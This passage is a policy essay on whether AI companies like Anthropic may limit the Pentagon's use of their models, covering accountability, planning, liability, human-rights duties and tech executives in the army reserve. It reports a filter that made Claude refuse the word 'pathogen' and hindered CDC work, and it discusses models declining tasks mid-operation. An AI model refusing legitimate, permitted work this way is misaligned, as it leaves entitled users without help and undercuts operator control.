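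Leaders of companies with large military businesses have made similar arguments. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in The Washington Post in 2019 that technology executives should not make policy. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, has also argued that elected leaders should set the rules for the military. Both men have a commercial interest in this position, though that doesn't make them wrong. Promising never to restrict the customer helps sell software to the Pentagon, and their companies can win work that more hesitant rivals turn down. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, recalls that Palantir was ready to replace Google when Google left Project Maven.

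A critic could reply that officials answer to the public less than the argument assumes. The Pentagon still had not released its report on the Minab school strike when Americans voted in November. That delay is a good reason to make officials disclose more, but it does little to support giving power to executives, whom voters cannot remove.

### A commander's plan

A second objection is that giving companies authority could cause operations to fail. Commanders have to know what their equipment will do, and they cannot plan operations if a supplier might change its mind. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, relied on this concern when it upheld one of the designations of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, MeriTalk reported.

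This objection is strong against unpredictable limits but much weaker against predictable ones. If a model's contract excludes autonomous weapons, a commander can plan to use something else for that job, just as she plans around a truck that needs fuel every 500 kilometres. Planning is much harder with a service like Starlink, whose terms exclude weapons but whose owner tolerated many military uses and then objected to some.

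Anthropic's limits were in between. Thayer called them "extremely vague", and he is partly right. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, supports Anthropic's right to refuse but considers its term "fully autonomous weapons" technically imprecise. It is unclear whether a Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as one, because its crew can stop it from firing. If the company decides such questions as they arise, the limit is no longer fixed and the company in effect has a veto.

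"Any lawful use" is also vague. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues ask in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* who gets to interpret the law when a company and a military disagree. Under the Pentagon's clause, its own lawyers do. That makes planning easier because a commander can get an answer from inside the chain of command, but it also removes any outside check on the lawyers' interpretation.

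Applied consistently, the planning objection would rule out most modern software. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that under the court's reasoning the government could designate a company merely because it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay. A military that wants reliable software can instead demand, and pay for, a fixed version of the product, months of notice before any withdrawal, and time to train its staff on a competitor's product.

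### Ford's bombers and the baker's bread

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argued against giving AI companies a say by comparing them with other military suppliers (The Washington Times, 2026). Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant in Michigan during the Second World War and never asked to review target lists. Oshkosh, which makes armoured vehicles, does not publicly question where the army drives them. Nobody asks a mechanic to approve a fighter jet's flight path, or a mess hall's baker to approve the rules of engagement. Leamer's group has its own interests, as an offshoot of a political fund whose backers include AI investors and OpenAI's president.

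The comparison with target lists is unfair to Anthropic, which by Amodei's account had never objected to a particular operation. Ford also had no control over its bombers after delivery, unlike a company that provides an AI service. Earlier arms makers had no veto partly because they had no way to exercise one. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, observes that the Pentagon used to build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production, whereas private firms with global shareholders now develop the most advanced AI. The earlier history does not settle what terms a company should be able to ask for now.

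Some suppliers have refused governments. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The same year Pfizer barred its distributors from supplying its drugs for executions, which were legal in many US states. Several states then looked for other suppliers or methods, much as the Pentagon did when Google left Maven. Pfizer's decision is a close precedent for a usage policy because it restricted a lawful use of a product the company sold mainly for other purposes.

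The law has also sometimes expected suppliers to refuse. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two men to death for supplying Zyklon B gas to concentration camps when they knew the SS was using it to murder people. A supplier who knows his product is being used for a crime cannot excuse himself by saying he only supplied it. But the case concerned one of the worst crimes in history, so it does not support a company veto over lawful strikes.

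### Power without liability

Suppose an air defence battery relies on a company's software to distinguish incoming missiles from aircraft. The company's chief executive decides the war has become too dangerous and switches the software off, and a missile kills 12 soldiers. An officer who did the same could face a court-martial. The executive would face questions from his board and perhaps a lawsuit, which he might win. Command responsibility would not apply either, because nobody under him would have committed a crime.

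The people harmed by a bad decision to use force would have almost no power over the executive who made it, which is a good reason to deny executives authority over AI weapons. A contract requiring the company to pay heavy damages would make an executive more careful, but he would not pay them himself and could keep his job.

The objection also applies to companies that set no limits. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a vendor is paid and leaves every decision to the military. If its software helps select a school as a target, *Koohi*, the ruling on the Vincennes, would probably protect the vendor from lawsuits by the victims' families. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that using AI for judgments about war "detaches responsibility" from officers, the Pentagon and ultimately the president. If so, soldiers could come to rely on software that neither its maker nor its users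 properly answer for.

A fairer rule would tie a vendor's liability to the control it keeps. A company that delivers a finished model and cannot change it afterwards would answer for the model's design and for hiding known faults. If the company can still change the software during a war, it would also answer for those changes. Vendors would probably respond by giving up some control, which would address much of the Pentagon's concern.

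### What vendors know about their models

The best argument for listening to vendors is that they know how their products fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI supported him in a court brief, writing that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). They wrote in their personal capacities and had no obvious commercial reason to help Anthropic, a competitor.

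A company's knowledge of its model's faults does not by itself justify binding limits on the model's use. A crane maker can state the maximum load and leave the builder to decide what to lift. The Pentagon also tests models itself and knows more about combat than any software company. Anthropic could not see what officers typed into Claude, so it had no direct way to learn how the model performed in operations. Knowing a model's faults also gives a company no special insight into whether a surveillance law is fair.

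Warning the buyer that a weapon is unreliable may still be too weak a safeguard, because the civilians it puts at risk had no part in the contract, and the commander who releases it may be under pressure to use it. A vendor's test report may be ignored by a department as worried about delay as Hegseth's. Refusing to sell the model for use in that weapon would at least require someone to answer the vendor's objection.

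The Internet Governance Project says that companies understand their own systems in more detail than governments do, but calls controls built into those systems a crude way to govern behaviour. By its account, Anthropic had programmed Claude to refuse the word "pathogen", which hindered work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff there have good reason to use the word, and a filter that detects it cannot distinguish a public health researcher from a terrorist.

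A better use of vendors' knowledge would be a limit that depends on test results. The contract could exclude autonomous targeting until the model passed an independently run test that both sides had agreed on, such as telling ambulances from rocket launchers under jamming. Such a limit would suit Anthropic's argument about weapons, which was always about current models, but not its argument about surveillance, which would become more pressing as the models improved.

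### Where the law is behind

Rostoum illustrates the surveillance problem with a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such a person would be so rare that an intelligence agency would assign her only to important targets, which would protect everyone else. Software that handles every dialect at once removes that protection without any change in the law. Anthropic tried to replace that protection with a contract term. According to the Internet Governance Project, it asked the Pentagon to rule out bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused.

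Thayer responds that an argument about the government's surveillance powers belongs in Congress. He is right that Congress should ultimately settle it, but Congress has not acted, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill to write similar limits into law is about to lapse. A company that waited for a statute would meanwhile be supplying surveillance it considered wrong. It seems reasonable for the company to decline that work until Congress decides, as long as it doesn't claim to be deciding for everyone else.

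Some academics who share Anthropic's worries still consider limits set by vendors a poor substitute for law. Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace a proper system of governance. Officials and companies negotiated the terms behind closed doors, under time pressure and without congressional oversight, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. She also considers the government's rules weak, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a policy and not a statute.

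Dorsey and colleagues call Anthropic's limits "quite minimal", though stricter than its competitors'. The limits might still allow targeting software that leaves a person to approve each strike, the kind the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Companies can also drop their limits at will, and faster than a legislature can repeal a law. Dorsey and colleagues note that Anthropic published a looser version of its general safety policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. That policy governs how Anthropic develops its own models and is separate from the two military limits.

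### When the official checks are weak

Amodei's January essay on the abuse of AI inside democracies is based on the idea that a government can misuse the military while the people meant to stop it lack the information or the will. An outside company that refuses may then be one of the few remaining obstacles.

A group of retired officers and former service secretaries, 22 by Newsday's count, gave Anthropic some support on this point. Their brief warned of "misuse of powerful national security authorities by civilian political leadership" to punish a company that had displeased it. They argued that "a military grounded in the rule of law" is weaker when the government acts without a legal basis, and that scaring away technology companies could leave troops with worse equipment. But as Lima-Strong and Hendrix summarise the brief, the signatories objected to the designation and did not ask for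 companies to have any role in command. They defended a supplier's freedom to disagree and accept the commercial consequences.

That freedom is limited if refusing can lead to a designation. In her dissent at the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Free speech groups argued in another brief that forcing Anthropic to change what Claude will say amounts to compelled speech. This argument is more convincing for a model that writes essays than for one that ranks targets, because a list of coordinates does not express the company's opinion.

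Companies would be an unreliable check on government even without such threats. They see little of what happens on secret networks, and they depend on the same government for contracts. A competitor can undo a refusal within hours, as OpenAI did with its agreement. Some people admire Amodei for resisting the Pentagon, but Elon Musk had the same power, and it left Ukrainian troops unsure whether their drones would stay connected. A rule that lets executives obstruct a government that deserves it would also let them obstruct one that doesn't.

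The Internet Governance Project proposes keeping companies' safeguards and backing them with law. Statutes would protect a company from retaliation when it resists an unreasonable demand and deter competitors from abandoning their own standards. This division of work is sensible, but officials who want fewer restrictions would have little reason to propose it.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what companies owe to people whom their business affects. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, drafted them for the United Nations, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They say that companies should respect human rights whether or not governments meet their own obligations, and that companies should also respect the laws of war in armed conflict. For an AI vendor, this would involve several steps:

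1. Publish a commitment to respect human rights.
2. Investigate how customers might use the product to harm people, before signing a contract and for as long as it lasts.
3. Avoid causing or contributing to harm, and use any leverage over a customer to prevent harm linked to the product.
4. If leverage fails, consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving could itself do.
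5. Help to put right any harm that the company caused or contributed to.

These principles give companies a reason to set limits even if they don't know better than generals, because a vendor that asks what its product might do to people is looking after its own conduct. The principles also protect everyone, so a company that worries only about surveillance of Americans meets them only in part. Dorsey and colleagues want AI firms and their investors to bring their internal governance into line with the laws of war and human rights standards.

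The principles are not binding law, and no body enforces them. They set out how companies should use their influence but give them no authority over governments. Companies also struggle to investigate harm when a customer's work is secret. Microsoft did not know what the Israeli archive on its servers contained until journalists reported it, and Anthropic could not find out whether Claude had been involved in the Minab strike. A vendor that took the principles seriously would have to require more information before selling, or turn down classified work it could not properly assess.

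Some rights groups think vendors have already failed this duty. In a brief supporting neither side, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other organisations argued that the military's use of Claude is illegal because it leaves people too little time to judge whether targets are lawful. They accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes", including in Iran. No court has found this, and too little is publicly known about Claude's part in any particular strike to support the accusation. But Anthropic's two limits do not address the groups' criticism of the speed of targeting.

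### From refusing to sell to approving strikes

Every argument for company limits supports letting a company decline to supply the air defence battery's sorting software in the first place, and even Thayer accepts this kind of refusal. At that point no crew depends on the software, so no commander has to rewrite a plan and nobody has died because an executive changed his mind. The army can also buy from a competitor.

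A company's refusal to supply the military becomes harder to defend if only that company can make the software and soldiers will die without it. Even then, the government has a remedy that respects the chain of command, because the president can use the Defense Production Act to make some companies supply the military. Courts might disagree about whether the act can also force a company to change a model. But elected officials who use the act have to defend that decision in public, which provides the accountability to voters that critics say companies lack.

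If the company sells the software on condition that the crew approves every launch, the army's lawyers can read that term before the army signs, and officers can train with it. The democratic objection is weak in this case because officials accepted the limit, and the planning objection applies only if the wording is unclear. "Approves every launch" could mean approving each missile separately or a whole salvo at once. The contract should settle such questions in advance and require the software to keep running while a court or arbitrator decides any that remain. Secret terms are a separate problem because Congress and voters cannot judge them.

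Refusals built into the software are more troubling. If the model declines to classify a radar track in the middle of an attack, the crew cannot argue with it or ask what the company meant. On the other hand, a system that refused to label Flight 655 an F-14 might have saved 290 people. The army could reasonably insist on a full list of what the model will decline, tests of those refusals under realistic conditions, and a way for an authorised officer to override them. The vendor could then no longer guarantee that its refusals would hold, but they would still warn the crew. If the software recorded each override with the officer's name, the decision would stay in the chain of command and an investigator could question the person who made it.

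All the main objections apply if the company cuts the software off during an attack. The crew would have no time to replace it and no way to remove the executive responsible, who would probably face no penalty. The arguments for company limits do little to justify his decision. He could have disclosed the software's faults earlier, and he cannot call the cutoff a simple refusal to deal when he has already let soldiers rely on him. Even under the Guiding Principles, he should consider the harm that leaving would do. The order Musk allegedly gave during the Kherson offensive is open to all these objections, unlike his refusal at Crimea.

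The exception is when a vendor knows that soldiers are using its service to commit a serious crime, such as a massacre. Their commander then has no legitimate plan for the vendor to disrupt, and an executive who knowingly keeps helping could face prosecution. Vendors will rarely have such knowledge. The governments fighting a war or supplying the weapons should judge whether a lawful attack might escalate it, which was the fear Musk cited at Crimea. Storing an archive of phone calls is different, because a company can usually give notice and withdraw the storage without leaving anyone defenceless.

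Nobody in the Anthropic dispute openly argued for giving an executive a vote on each strike. Amodei disclaimed that role, and vendors' knowledge of their models does not justify it, since a company that understands a model's error rate still knows little about the target. The closest proposal, which Michael attributed to Anthropic, was for the Pentagon to call the company for permission to make an exception. A contract could meet the same need by letting a named senior defence official authorise an exception in an emergency and requiring that official to tell the company and a congressional committee afterwards.

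### Executives in uniform

When the Pentagon was criticising unelected technology executives, four of them were already officers in the army reserve. In June 2025 the army set up a reserve unit called Detachment 201. It swore in Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. All four became lieutenant colonels without having served before, and were to take a two-week training course afterwards.

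The four lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201 serve part-time as "senior advisors" on particular projects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They command no combat troops and have no authority to approve strikes. A lieutenant colonel often leads a battalion of several hundred soldiers but is fairly junior inside the Pentagon. The rank also meant that the four didn't need Senate confirmation, which is required for anyone the army commissions directly as a colonel.

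The arrangement addresses part of the democratic objection. These executives have sworn an oath, military law applies to them while they are on duty, and a superior can end their assignments. They advise generals, who are free to ignore them. But they keep their civilian jobs, and their companies sell to the department they advise. Around the time of the ceremony, Meta announced a partnership with Anduril on military equipment, and OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Palantir already had a $759 million army contract for AI.

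The executives did not agree to stay out of their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Steve Warren, an army spokesman, told critics that the executives were not senior decision-makers and would not make purchasing decisions. He said the army wanted competition and had no interest in favouring anyone. Sankar promised to give his army pay to a charity for soldiers' families, but that pay was not the main concern, since he had sold about $368 million of Palantir stock the year before. Many officers and defence officials liked the idea of recruiting such people but worried that competitors would suspect favouritism in any later contract, and worried that almost no one was checking for conflicts of interest.

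A federal criminal law bars government officers, including reservists while they serve, from taking part in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The law would clearly cover Sankar if he helped choose between Palantir and a rival. Whether it covers general advice on what kinds of technology the army will need is less clear. That advice can be worth more to a company than any single contract, because the army bases later requirements on it.

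A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the first four with influencing the army's analysis of munitions supplies, its investments in its own factories and its "foundational strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technologies". It does not say who advised on what. Palantir and Anduril, Meta's partner, both sell to the military in these fields. The advice may have been excellent and proper, but outsiders cannot check.

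DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reported that the army commissioned three more executives in June 2026. They were Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. According to the U.S. Army, Pullara said the army needs people who can judge a system's design and advise a general on the same day. This role carries a risk when the adviser is an investor, because he might have a stake in the company behind the system. The navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

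The executives' advice could shape which weapons the army wants long before anyone drafts a usage policy. The army could reduce suspicion by publishing each executive's assignments and financial interests, and by barring them all from advising on any field in which their companies sell. The bar would deprive the army of some expertise, since the executives know those fields best.
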